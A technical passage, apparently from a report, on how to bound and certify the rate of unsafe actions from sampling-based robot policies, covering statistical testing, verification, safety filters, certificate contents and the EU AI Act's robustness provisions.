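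As a simpler safeguard, the overseer can make a tenth of the n runs with ordinary noise. These are likely to reveal any failure region with a natural probability above about 30/n. For much rarer regions, the overseer still depends on the rare-event search having covered them. Rare-event methods are therefore better for rejecting a policy than for approving one, because any failure they find is real, but a low estimate of the failure probability may only mean that they missed a failure region.

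### Observations outside the test

Even if a billion actions sampled for one camera image are all safe, that puts no limit on the unsafe rate for the next image. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared how small changes to camera images affect several robot policies in simulation, using both random changes and changes chosen to make the policy fail. Diffusion Policy's success rates were as follows.

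| Task | Normal images | Random changes | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Move a can | 97% | 99% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 96% | 96% | 1% |

In the lifting task, the policy succeeded in all 150 trials with normal images, which limits its failure rate there to about 2%. With the chosen change to the images, it failed 53% of the time. Random changes revealed almost none of this weakness, so testing more of them wouldn't have helped much. The success rate of implicit behavioural cloning with gradient-free search fell only from 76% to 69% in the lifting task, but it almost never succeeded in the other two tasks, even with normal images. A failed task doesn't necessarily involve an unsafe action, but these results show that a policy can pass every trial on normal inputs and still fail often when someone chooses the inputs.

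For a Langevin policy, an overseer can work out how far a tested bound extends. Suppose the energy gradients for two observations differ in length by at most G at every action, and the policy draws its start in the same way for both. One step's average position then differs by at most hG/2, while the noise has variance h. Adding up the Rényi divergence over K steps and choosing the best order gives

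q_K(B|s′) ≤ exp(−(√L − √κ)²), where L = log(1/q_K(B|s)) and κ = KhG²/8,

provided that κ is smaller than L. With 100 steps of size 0.01 and G = 1, a bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for the tested observation becomes one in 18 million for the other. With G = 4, it becomes only about one in 9,000. For comparison, the steepest slope between the valleys in the two-valley example is about 17.

So a bound can extend to similar observations only if the overseer proves a limit on G that covers every action. Testing can't provide that proof, and two images that look alike to a person may produce very different gradients. The argument also fails for policies that add no noise to their steps, such as EBT-Policy, because a small change in the gradient can then send a chain into a different valley with certainty.

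### Trials on real robots

In many tasks, nobody can tell from an action alone whether it is unsafe. The same push may be harmless or may knock over a pan, depending on friction, so the overseer has to run the robot or a simulator. Robot trials are slow and seldom fully independent. *Physical AI* warns that shared set-ups, operators and continuous operation can make their results correlated. If 100 trials use ten table layouts and the layout alone decides the result, they provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials. If none of them fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is then 26% instead of 3%.

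Testers can also invalidate a bound by deciding when to stop after seeing the results. Suppose a policy is exactly at the permitted limit and has a 5% chance of passing a clean-draw test. If an overseer restarts the test after every failure, the policy has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

Sequential tests let people check results as they arrive. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two policies by keeping a score X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with results r₀ and r₁ between 0 and 1, they multiply the score by

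1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

having chosen ξ between 0 and 1 before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the expected score never rises. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that X ever reaches 20 to 5%, so the researchers can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as it does.

When applied to existing results from five simulated and five real tasks, with partial credit for completing parts of a task, the test needed 598 of the 2,000 planned simulated trials and 286 of the 500 planned robot trials. The best test based only on success or failure needed 1,280 simulated trials and 376 robot trials. These savings still depend on independent trials under the same conditions.

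An overseer can use the same idea to test whether the rate of unsafe actions is below ε. They start a score at 1, multiply it by 1 + ε/2 after each safe action and by (1 + ε)/2 after each unsafe one, and stop when the score reaches 20. If every action is safe, this takes about 6/ε actions, twice as many as the rule of three. Each unsafe action roughly halves the score and adds about 1.4/ε actions to the test, whereas a single unsafe action would fail the rule-of-three test.

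When testers can fix a maximum number of trials in advance, they can do slightly better. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, spread the permitted 5% error evenly over the planned trials and calculate beforehand which results justify stopping. Their test used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and the test could have stopped after 19 trials of each. When two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, the test reached no decision. Since 100 trials of each policy were too few to settle an eight-point difference, trials on this scale can't establish a one-in-a-million safety limit.

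Simulation can replace some of the robot trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both on the robot and in simulation, plus many more in simulation alone. In the simplest version, their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

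The second term corrects the simulator's bias. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations of a diffusion policy, the method narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that width without simulation would have taken over 25% more robot trials. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another test, where the correlation was about −0.05, simulation didn't help.

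A random policy makes the pairing harder because it may draw different actions on the robot and in the simulator, even from the same starting position. Badithela and colleagues therefore use the same random seed in both and average the simulated results over small changes in position.

This method measures average performance and can't certify that failures are very rare. If 60 paired trials contain no unsafe actions on the robot or in simulation, the robot's rate of unsafe actions could still be about 5% in situations where the simulator shows none. More simulations can't reduce that uncertainty.

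### Calibrating against a policy already known to be safe

An overseer may already have a slow or cautious policy with an acceptable record. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from such a policy, π₀, to decide how far a new policy, π₁, may depart from it. They combine the two as

π_β(a|s) = min{π₁(a|s), β π₀(a|s)} / ψ(s),

where ψ(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β gives almost the safe policy, and a large β gives almost the new one.

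To choose β, they collect actions from π₀ and record the loss from each, such as 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one. For each candidate β, they reweight these losses by how much more or less likely π_β is than π₀ to take each action. They then add a term for the next action, assuming it has the worst possible loss. They start from the smallest β and raise it as long as the total stays within the permitted risk α.

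The theorem states that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, M − α) · δ,

where M is the largest possible loss and δ limits how much the chosen β changes, on average and in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and doesn't depend on how the developer trained π₁. It rests on these assumptions:

- The safe policy's true expected loss is at most α.
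- Losses have a known upper limit.
- Each policy gives some probability to every action that the other can take.
- Some β passes the calibration check.
- The mix of situations stays the same.
- The weights are exact, although in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

The method worked in the experiments at moderate levels of risk. In a simulated sequence-design task, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without the method, which kept that share under control. At some settings it also improved the best designs, because fewer of the policy's attempts were invalid. In three data-selection tasks, it held the rate of rule violations to the chosen 20%.

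Much lower limits again require a lot of data. Even if all n calibration actions are safe and equally weighted, the allowance for the next action is 1/(n + 1). A limit of one in a million therefore requires about a million calibration actions, and the robot example requires 360 million. The stability term δ must be correspondingly small.

The guarantee is also an average over situations and calibration sets. For a single observation, the overseer can use the density-ratio argument instead. Since π_β never exceeds β/ψ(s) times the safe policy π₀, its chance of an unsafe action is at most β/ψ(s) times that of π₀. This helps only if the overseer can bound π₀'s chance of an unsafe action for that observation.

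Sampling policies pose a further problem, because the method needs the probability density of each action under both policies. Nobody can calculate this density for q_K. Using p instead would describe a policy the robot doesn't run. Prinster and colleagues suggest that estimating the densities or their ratios may work when exact values aren't available, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

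If both policies are uncorrected Langevin samplers with random starts, the overseer could treat the whole chain as the action. The density of a chain is the density of its start multiplied by one Gaussian density per step, so the ratio between the two policies is easy to calculate. The robot would then accept or reject whole chains. But over 100 steps in 12 dimensions, these ratios can vary so widely that only a β close to the safe policy passes the check.

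## Can unsafe actions be ruled out by formal verification or by design?

A formal verifier treats the sampler as an ordinary computation and tries to prove that no observation in a chosen range leads to an unsafe action. Repeated draws can't cover every observation in the range. Published results don't come close to verifying a 100-step chain on a full-sized network, so it is usually more practical to restrict or check the action that the sampler returns. This rules out unsafe actions however badly the chain mixes, provided the description of unsafe actions is correct.

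### The sampler as one long network

The overseer chooses a range for each input of the unrolled sampler: the observation, the starting point and the noise. The verifier then computes a set containing every action the policy could return for inputs in those ranges. If that set doesn't overlap the unsafe set B, the policy can't act unsafely for any of them. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification, because it ignores what happens after the action, and describes it as the most mature kind of verification.

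The simplest way to compute the set is interval bound propagation, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes for classifiers. The verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in each layer, ending with a box that contains all possible outputs. A Langevin step uses the gradient of the energy, so the verifier must also bound the backward pass that computes it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this to bound how much tampered training data can change a network. The same arithmetic works for gradients with respect to an action.

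Interval arithmetic can compute a growing range for a set that is actually shrinking. In the Gaussian toy case, one step without noise maps a to a − 0.05a, so if a lies between −1 and 1, the result lies between −0.95 and 0.95. Interval arithmetic gives −1.05 to 1.05 because it treats the two appearances of a as unrelated numbers. After 100 steps, the computed range is 131 times as wide as the original, while the true range is only 0.6% as wide as the original.

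Zonotopes avoid this error. A zonotope is a set of points c + Gβ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. If the action and its gradient share the same β, the verifier can subtract one from the other correctly. It still has to approximate every nonlinear part of the network, and the approximation errors build up over the sampling steps.

### Why bounds grow near a ridge

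Even a verifier that tracks these dependencies perfectly has trouble with the two-valley energy. With the same noise, one step multiplies the distance between two nearby actions by

1 − (h/2) E″(a).

At a = 0, near the top of the ridge, E″ is −40, so with h = 0.01 the factor is 1.2. A bound that assumes this factor at every step grows as follows.

| Steps | Largest growth in distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
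| 20 | 38 |
| 100 | 80 million |

Real chains don't spread that far, because they soon leave the ridge. At the bottom of the unsafe valley, the factor is about 0.62, so nearby chains come together again. A verifier can use this if it divides the starting points into small ranges and follows each range separately. This takes little computation in one dimension, but dividing each of 12 dimensions into ten ranges produces a trillion boxes.

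Some of the spread, however, reflects the policy's actual behaviour. Even without noise, two starts 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the ridge end up about 2 apart. A more precise method can't make the set of possible actions small, because the policy can return actions from either valley.

Convex energies have no ridges, so they avoid this problem. If the curvature is always between α and L, one step multiplies distances by at most

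β = max(|1 − hα/2|, |1 − hL/2|),

which is below 1 whenever α is positive and h is below 4/L. Uncertainty about the start then dies away, and uncertainty about the observation adds up to a limited amount. The cost is that the policy can no longer represent two separate good actions.

### Gaussian noise has no limit

A Gaussian noise value can be arbitrarily large, so the verifier can't cover every possible value with a finite box. The overseer can instead set a limit on each value and add the chance of exceeding it to the final bound. If the verifier proves that every start and noise sequence in a set N gives a safe action, then

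q_K(B|s) ≤ probability that the start and noise fall outside N.

A 100-step chain in 12 dimensions uses 1,200 noise values.

| Limit on each value, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one value exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 420,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 330 million |

A slightly wider limit therefore makes the failure probability tiny. But the verifier must prove safety even if every value reaches its limit in the worst direction. In the two-valley example, noise of one standard deviation to the right at every step carries a chain from −1 past 0 in 33 steps. So a box that allows such noise contains unsafe outcomes, even though the policy that starts at −1 acts unsafely only about once in 20,000 decisions.

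Limiting the sum of the squared noise values doesn't help either, because that sum is only 33 for the path just described, compared with about 100 for 100 ordinary noise values. The crossing is rare because all the noise has to point the same way, and neither limit depends on the noise's direction.

In one dimension, an overseer can account for it by dividing the line into cells, bounding the chance of moving from each cell to every other cell in one step, and combining these bounds over 100 steps. Like the earlier grids, this becomes impractical in 12 dimensions.

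A contracting chain allows a much better probability bound in any number of dimensions. Take a safety measure f, such as the height of a gripper, that changes by at most one unit when the action moves by one unit. Noise added j steps before the end can change the final value by at most √h · β^j per unit of noise. Adding the squares of these effects and applying a standard inequality for Gaussian variables gives, for a fixed start,

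P(f exceeds its mean by t or more) ≤ exp(−t²(1 − β²) / (2h)).

In the toy case, this shows that an action 6.4 or more above the mean has a probability of at most 2.1 in a billion, which is below the robot limit of 2.8 in a billion from the previous section. A worst-case analysis that cuts off the noise at seven standard deviations would allow actions as far as 44 from the centre. The overseer still has to bound the mean and prove that β is below 1 for every action and observation covered.

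### What verifiers have handled

Iterating a network can make verification very hard even when the network is narrow. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether any input in one region reaches another region within T applications of a network with at most four neurons per layer. This problem is NP-complete if the verifier's running time may grow with T. If the running time may grow only with the number of digits in T, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit on T, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always answer correctly.

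A policy that stops after 100 steps belongs to the first case. The theorem covers arbitrary networks, whereas a Langevin step has to follow the gradient of an energy, so the theorem doesn't prove that samplers are equally hard to verify. But verifying even a single application of a network this narrow is NP-complete, so making the energy network narrow isn't enough to guarantee easy verification.

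The available verification tools don't target policies that sample actions by Langevin dynamics or MCMC. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolbox that supports recurrent networks and neural ODEs, the latter of which produce an output by following a learned direction field, but its list of supported networks includes no diffusion or energy-based samplers. Exact analysis can take exponentially longer as the number of neurons whose behaviour is uncertain grows, so the toolbox can also draw samples and give a statistical guarantee.

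The proof also has to cover the weights the robot actually uses, which developers often round to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers, allowing errors in one layer as large as those from 8-bit rounding. Their method proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other images may also be safe, but the bounds were too loose to tell.

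Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the practical limit for formal verification at a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often contain millions. When they tried to bound the motion of a neural ODE planner with 756 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit, although the real trajectories stayed bounded. Even an energy network with 200 hidden neurons would be difficult to verify, because 100 sampling steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, involve about 40,000 neuron-sized operations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early reachability methods for robot controllers also had large over-approximation errors.

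EBT-Policy would be even harder to verify than its size suggests. Its step size is proportional to exp(E), so if the verifier can bound the energy only to within one unit either way, the step size can vary by a factor of 7.4. The verifier would also have to cover every step at which the policy might stop.

The closest success so far is *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its robot policy turns an image into ten consecutive actions with a single step of flow matching, which follows a learned direction field from a starting point to the actions. The starting point is computed from the image, so there is no sampling noise to bound. Huang and colleagues leave the large image network out of the set calculation and compress its output to 32 numbers. They then pass a zonotope around those numbers through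 the rest of the policy, and train the policy to keep the resulting set small.

After this training, the computed set was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change found by a deliberate search. With three other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. The true worst case lies between the search result and the computed set, so even the better bound may be very loose.

Huang and colleagues therefore base their deployment guarantee on samples. They moved the camera randomly by up to one degree and one millimetre in each direction, and measured how far the actions changed in 200 test set-ups. From these measurements they calculated a radius that bounds the change in a new set-up with at least 99% probability. Set-based training reduced the median radius from 0.191 to 0.111. The guarantee covers the change from the normal action, so the overseer must separately show that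 the normal action is far enough from B. As with conformal policy control, a much lower failure rate would need far more data.

The smaller sets may come with lower performance. Across ten tasks with the normal camera, set-based training averaged 59% success, compared with 67% for training on altered images alone. The comparison used one training run per task, and set-based training did better on some tasks.

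Verification can handle longer chains when the problem has a simple structure. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park et al., 2024) verifies gradient-based algorithms for convex quadratic problems by searching for the problem instance and starting point that leave the largest error after K steps. With 20 variables, the method reached K = 40 within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for a basic version. Part of the improvement came from combining intervals with convergence theory. If the theory proves that later steps are small, the verifier can remove any part of the computed set that would require a large step.

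This suggests designing the energy so that a verifier can use its structure. In *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026), a training penalty encourages nearby runs of a diffusion sampler to converge. The sampler adds no noise after the random start. Abyaneh and colleagues prove that two runs end at most exp(Λ) times their initial distance apart, where Λ is the sampler's strongest local stretching, summed over the run. A strongly negative Λ would make the final action almost independent of the start.

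But the penalty applies only to the actions and noise levels seen in training, and it uses an estimate of the stretching at each one. To certify a policy, the overseer would need a proven limit on Λ for every action the sampler can pass through. Abyaneh and colleagues also warn that too strong a penalty can make the policy lose modes.

### Restricting the returned action

Projection is the simplest way to guarantee safety regardless of how the sampler behaves. If the sampled action is outside a known safe set, the policy replaces it with the nearest action inside. The chance of an unsafe action is then zero, even if the chain started from a bad point or the learned energy is wrong. Projection takes almost no computation when the safe set is a box, such as a set of speed limits, but finding the nearest safe action can be hard when the set has an irregular shape.

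The replacement can also be an action that the policy would almost never choose. Projecting the two-valley policy's actions onto a ≤ 0 moves the unsafe ones, 49% of the total, to a = 0, which is almost exactly at the top of the ridge. The target density there is about 100,000 times lower than at the bottom of the safe valley. Such an action satisfies the constraint but may well fail the task.

A corrected chain can instead apply the restriction at every step, by starting from a safe action and rejecting any proposal in B, as the Metropolis rule would if p were zero there. Every state is then safe, and the stationary distribution is p restricted to the safe set. In the two-valley example this also makes the chain faster, since only one valley remains. In other cases the restriction can split the safe set into regions that the chain can't move between, which hurts performance but not safety.

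Rejection with a fallback works with any sampler. The policy draws an action, returns it if a check finds it safe, and otherwise tries again. After a fixed number of failures, it uses a fallback action that the developer has shown to be safe, such as braking. With a limit of ten draws, each from a fresh start, the two-valley policy would use the fallback about once in 1,250 decisions. With the same limit, a policy that produces 99.9% unsafe actions in some situation would still be safe there, but it would be useless because it would use the fallback 99% of the time.

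This assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of them, independently for each draw. When 99.9% of actions are unsafe, a single draw gives a 1% chance of an unsafe action, but allowing ten draws raises it to 9.5%, because each draw is another chance for the check to fail. An overseer with an imperfect check should therefore limit the number of draws and account for them in the bound.

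### Filters that look ahead

An action can be harmless now but leave the robot unable to avoid a collision a moment later. A control barrier function b(x) deals with this by measuring how much safety margin remains in state x, which includes the robot and its surroundings. It is zero or more in states the robot may enter. If f(x, a) is the next state, the filter allows an action only if

b(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

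If b starts at zero or more, this rule keeps it there. The filter usually replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

Suppose a robot must stay 0.3 metres from a person, and b is the distance minus 0.3. At a distance of 0.5 metres with γ = 0.5, the next action may bring the robot at most 0.1 metres closer. But a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 0.3 metres between decisions if the policy acts five times a second. A valid filter must account for that movement, the robot's braking distance and any error in the measured positions. It also needs at least one allowed action in every state it permits.

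Barrier functions are hard to find for complicated robots, so developers sometimes train a network to provide one. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function as a filter for a simulated vehicle, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They explain that training enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states. The mathematical guarantee requires the condition to hold at every state, so a learned barrier function without a proof provides only an estimate of safety.

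Guiding the sampler towards safer actions is also weaker than filtering its output. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains a diffusion policy with guidance from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. With perfect training, and on the training distribution, the guidance shifts each sampling step in the intended direction. This makes some actions more likely but doesn't by itself limit the probability of the others.

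Filters for diffusion policies must often check several actions together. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), which combines reachability checks with a path-consistent filter, notes that most such policies return a block of consecutive actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the policy plans again. A filter that changes one action can make the later ones unsuitable, because the policy chose them for a different position. Slowing down along the planned path avoids this, as long as the path ahead is clear enough for the robot to stop.

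Nath and colleagues instead verify a small controller that follows the planner's trajectories. The planner can be a diffusion model of any size, because the verifier treats each proposed trajectory as a fixed list of positions. For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, the controller had two hidden layers of eight neurons. The verifier proved in 36 minutes that the quadcopter would avoid the obstacle for 100 time steps, from every starting state and under every disturbance in the chosen ranges.

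In a simpler quadcopter test, 78.5% of a diffusion planner's trajectories were safe when followed directly, and 94.4% were safe with the controller. Using only trajectories that passed verification raised this to 100%. The developers build a library of these trajectories in advance, and at run time the robot follows the one closest to the planner's new proposal. The library needs about 300 verified draws to have a 95% chance of containing a close match for behaviour that the planner produces 1% of the time.

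The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot, a limit on disturbances and a correct map of obstacles. It applies to the controller's movements but not to q_K. A planner that hasn't converged can still propose bad trajectories, but the robot follows only verified ones.

### Replacing the sampler

Distillation trains an explicit network to reproduce the sampler's actions. *Langevin Policy for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects transitions from its Langevin policy and trains a generator on them. The robot then needs one pass through the generator to choose an action, instead of many gradient steps, and a verifier needs to analyse only that pass.

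The overseer can also bound the probability of an unsafe action without cutting off the noise, if the new network outputs the parameters of a suitable distribution. Suppose it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and a verifier proves that the mean never exceeds 0.2 and the standard deviation never exceeds 0.1 over a range of observations. The chance of an action above 1 is then below one in a quadrillion for each observation in that range. A single Gaussian can't represent two valleys, but the same calculation works for each component of a mixture of Gaussians.

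Distillation alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the distilled network can copy unsafe behaviour from the original sampler or introduce new errors. A formal proof applies only to the network that was verified, so the robot must run that network instead of the sampler.

Another approach keeps the sampler but makes its output density computable. Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues (2024), in *S2AC*, use Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a group of candidate actions together. Each candidate moves towards lower energy and pushes the others away. If a step F(a) = a + εv(a) is invertible, so that no two starting actions give the same result, the density changes by a known factor:

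log q_new(F(a)) = log q_old(a) − log |det(I + ε∇v(a))|.

The determinant measures how much the step stretches or squeezes space around a. Applying the formula at each step gives the density of the final action. For small steps, Messaoud and colleagues replace the log-determinant with ε times the trace of ∇v, which takes less computation. The total error is of order ε²dK for d dimensions and K steps.

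Langevin steps are not always invertible. In the two-valley example with h = 0.01, a step without noise maps both a = 2 and a = 0.73 to 0.79. With noise, the density is an average over every path to the final action, which is as hard to calculate as before. Clipping also breaks the formula, so S2AC draws extra candidates and discards those that leave the permitted range.

The trace formula is too rough an approximation for some safety calculations. With h = 0.01, it underestimates the density by a factor of about seven after 20 noise-free steps at the bottom of the unsafe valley. Calculating the determinant exactly avoids this error and is practical in 12 dimensions. The density could then supply the action probabilities that conformal policy control needs. To bound q_K(B), however, the overseer still has to integrate the density over B or prove an upper limit on the density within B.

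S2AC used only three sampling steps in training and outperformed its baselines in four of five simulated control environments. For deployment, Messaoud and colleagues distilled the sampler into a network that produces an action in a single pass. The sampler's density formula doesn't automatically apply to that network, so an overseer would have to analyse the network separately.

### Low energy doesn't mean safe

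Davies and colleagues suggest that EBT-Policy's energy can itself act as a verifier, with low energy marking an action as plausible and high energy marking it for rejection. In their example of a robot hanging up a tool, the predicted energy was high when an attempt failed and low after a successful retry. This supports using energy as a warning that the task has gone wrong.

A plausible action can still be unsafe, though. Training lowers the energy of actions that resemble the demonstrations, including any dangerous shortcut that a demonstrator took. Low energy doesn't even guarantee a resemblance to the training data, since Nijkamp and colleagues found that unrealistic images can have low energy.

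The policy's energy is also a poor check on its own mistakes, because the policy searches for low-energy actions. An error that makes the energy of unsafe actions too low can lead the policy to choose them and the check to accept them. In the two-valley example, every unsafe action has an energy of at least 1.49, so rejecting actions above 1.4 would remove all of them and only about 2% of the safe actions under p. But if the learned energies are 3 units too low on the unsafe side, as in the earlier example of a small score error, the two valleys are equally deep and the threshold passes unsafe actions as readily as safe ones.

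A fixed energy threshold can also fail when the observation changes. Adding 5 to the energy of every action for one observation leaves p unchanged, but can cause every previously accepted action to be rejected. EBT-Policy's training constrains the energy level to some extent, because its step size depends on that level. However, this ties the level to how far a candidate has to move towards a demonstration, not to how much harm it would do.

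To use the learned energy as a safety check, a developer would have to measure how often the check accepts actions known to be unsafe, including in situations absent from the demonstrations. Even if it accepted none of 3,000 independent examples, its error rate on similar cases could be 0.1%. A check that measures the distance to a person, or predicts a collision from a model of the robot, can also fail. But its errors don't come from the learned energy, so it can catch an unsafe action that the policy rates highly.

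## What should a safety certificate for a sampling policy state?

Other people rely on a safety certificate when they decide whether to run a system, so it should identify the policy, the situations it covers, and the probability of an unsafe action. "R-hat was below 1.01" provides none of this information. In the two-valley example, four chains can pass that test even when all of them are in the unsafe valley.

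A certificate should state that, for each observation in a specified set, q_K(B|s) is at most x with 95% confidence, and that a filter blocks the remaining unsafe proposals. An overseer can repeat the tests behind this claim, and further tests can refute it. Because q_K applies only to one exact combination of network and sampler, the certificate must first specify both.

### Settings to freeze

| Setting | What the certificate should record |
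|---|---|
| Network | A digital fingerprint of the weights the robot loads, after any rounding, and the code that prepares the observation |
| Start | The distribution of starting actions, and whether it depends on the previous action |
| Step | The full update formula, with h and the noise scale at every step |
| Length | K, or the exact stopping rule and its maximum number of steps |
| Clipping | The numerical limits on gradients, moves and actions, and the order in which the code applies them |
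| Random numbers | The generator, how it gets its seed and when it resets |
| Arithmetic | Numerical precision, processor type and library versions |
| Time | The deadline for each decision, and what the robot does after missing it |

The formula matters because "step size" can mean either h or the number that multiplies the gradient, h/2. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* uses the second meaning when it lists the step size for the correct sampler. In the toy case, an engineer who reads "0.1" as h gets a policy that returns an unsafe action 40% of the time after ten steps, compared with 16% if they read it as h/2.

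New training data can change a sampler's action limits even if nobody edits the sampler. Florence and colleagues set their limits at the smallest and largest actions in the training data, plus a buffer on each side of typically 5% of the range, without exceeding what the environment allowed. With a 5% buffer, if the demonstrations run from −1 to 1, the sampler can't return anything above 1.1. Adding one demonstration at 1.5 raises that limit to about 1.6, which allows actions that clipping used to rule out.

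The random number generator matters most for rare events. Programs often use the Box–Muller formula to turn uniform random fractions into Gaussian noise. If those fractions have 24 binary digits, the formula can't produce a value more than about 5.8 standard deviations from the mean. An action that requires a larger value can't occur with that generator, though it could occasionally occur with one that uses more digits.

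### Stopping rules and deadlines

Ji and colleagues describe Langevin sampling as computationally demanding, which gives developers good reason to cut chains short. But if a deadline interrupts the chain and the robot carries out the latest action, that action depends partly on the computer's workload, which affects how many steps the chain completes in time.

In the toy case, the policy returns an unsafe action 2.5% of the time after 100 steps and 40% of the time after ten. Suppose image processing takes longer when several people are in view, leaving time for only ten steps. If this affects 1% of decisions, the average rate rises only to 2.9%, even though the rate is 40% when several people are in view.

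A deadline can distort even a chain that has fully mixed. Murray, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Anytime Monte Carlo*, study chains whose steps take more or less time depending on the current state. An interruption is more likely to catch such a chain in a state that takes a long time to leave. If H is the time the computer needs for the next step and π is the chain's stationary distribution, the interrupted chain's distribution approaches

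π(a) · E[H|a] / E[H].

Suppose the sampler has reached p in the two-valley example, but a step from an unsafe action takes three times as long because the code runs an extra collision check. The chance of an interruption at an unsafe action is then 0.15/(0.95 + 0.15), or 14%, instead of 5%. Allowing more time doesn't reduce this bias. Murray and colleagues remove it by adding a chain. The program advances the chains in turn and, at the deadline, discards the one it was working on. *Anytime Parallel Tempering* (2020) applies the same idea to chains that swap states. This correction helps less with a short-run chain, because the number of completed steps still varies.

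It is simpler to fix K and use a safe fallback, such as stopping the arm, whenever a chain misses the deadline. The chance of returning an unsafe action is then

P(a_K is in B and the chain finishes in time) ≤ q_K(B|s),

so a limit on q_K(B|s) measured without a deadline still holds. Restarting late chains would break this argument. If only half the chains finish in time and the policy restarts until one does, the probability can be as high as 2q_K(B|s).

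An adaptive stopping rule needs a different test, because the policy may return any action along the chain. The overseer can measure the share of runs in which the chain visits any unsafe action, including the starting action. A limit on that share covers every stopping rule and deadline, because a chain that never visits an unsafe action cannot return one. The test is useful only if chains start in a safe region. The toy chain starts at an unsafe action, so it would fail every time.

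### When an update should void the certificate

The certificate can remain valid after an update if the policy still returns exactly the same action for every observation, start and noise sequence, and still finishes in time. New logging code may look harmless but stop the policy from finishing in time. Murray and colleagues describe book-keeping code that runs only when a chain accepts a proposal, which makes the duration of a step depend on the state.

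A change to the weights, K, step size, noise, clipping, starts or stopping rule should void the certificate unless the developer has a proof that covers it. Suppose a developer rounds the weights of a Langevin policy and proves that, at every action, the difference between the old and new energy gradients has length at most 0.1. The earlier formula for extending a bound from one observation to another then applies, because it only needs a limit on the difference between two gradients. Over 100 steps of size 0.01, a bound of 2.8 in a billion becomes 3.8 in a billion. If the developer has only compared the gradients at sampled actions, they have to repeat the tests.

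### Fixed seeds

A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same noise. Logging the seed lets an investigator replay a decision and find out, for example, whether the chain started in the wrong valley. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and leaves no record to show why.

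Replay works only if the arithmetic is identical too. Processors that add numbers in a different order round them differently, and near a ridge a tiny difference can change which valley the chain reaches. Logging the noise values themselves is safer. For 100 steps in 12 dimensions, at four bytes per number, they take up 4.8 kilobytes per decision, or about 170 megabytes an hour at ten decisions a second.

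Fixing the seed makes the policy deterministic, so the chance of an unsafe action for any one observation becomes either 0 or 1, but unsafe actions don't become rarer across observations. Suppose q_K(B|s) is one in 1,000 for each of 10,000 observations. With fresh noise, each observation leads to an unsafe action once in 1,000 tries. With a fixed seed, about ten of the observations lead to one every time, and the rest never do.

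A developer could also search for a seed that passes the tests. If the rate of unsafe actions is 1% for each of 100 test observations, and results are independent across observations, a seed has a 37% chance of passing them all. A few attempts will usually find such a seed, but the rate on new observations is still 1%. A fixed seed also helps attackers, who can search offline for an observation that triggers an unsafe action and know that it will work on the robot. Drawing seeds unpredictably and logging them allows replay without this weakness.

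### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and may achieve robustness through measures such as "backup or fail-safe plans".

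Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention sampling or randomness. Its consistency requirement applies to accuracy and robustness, not to individual outputs, so a policy that returns varying actions with a stable error rate could plausibly satisfy it. It would be harder to argue that a policy satisfies it if the error rate depends on the computer's workload. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions, and *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* (aai-institute) points out that the Act doesn't clearly define the terms.

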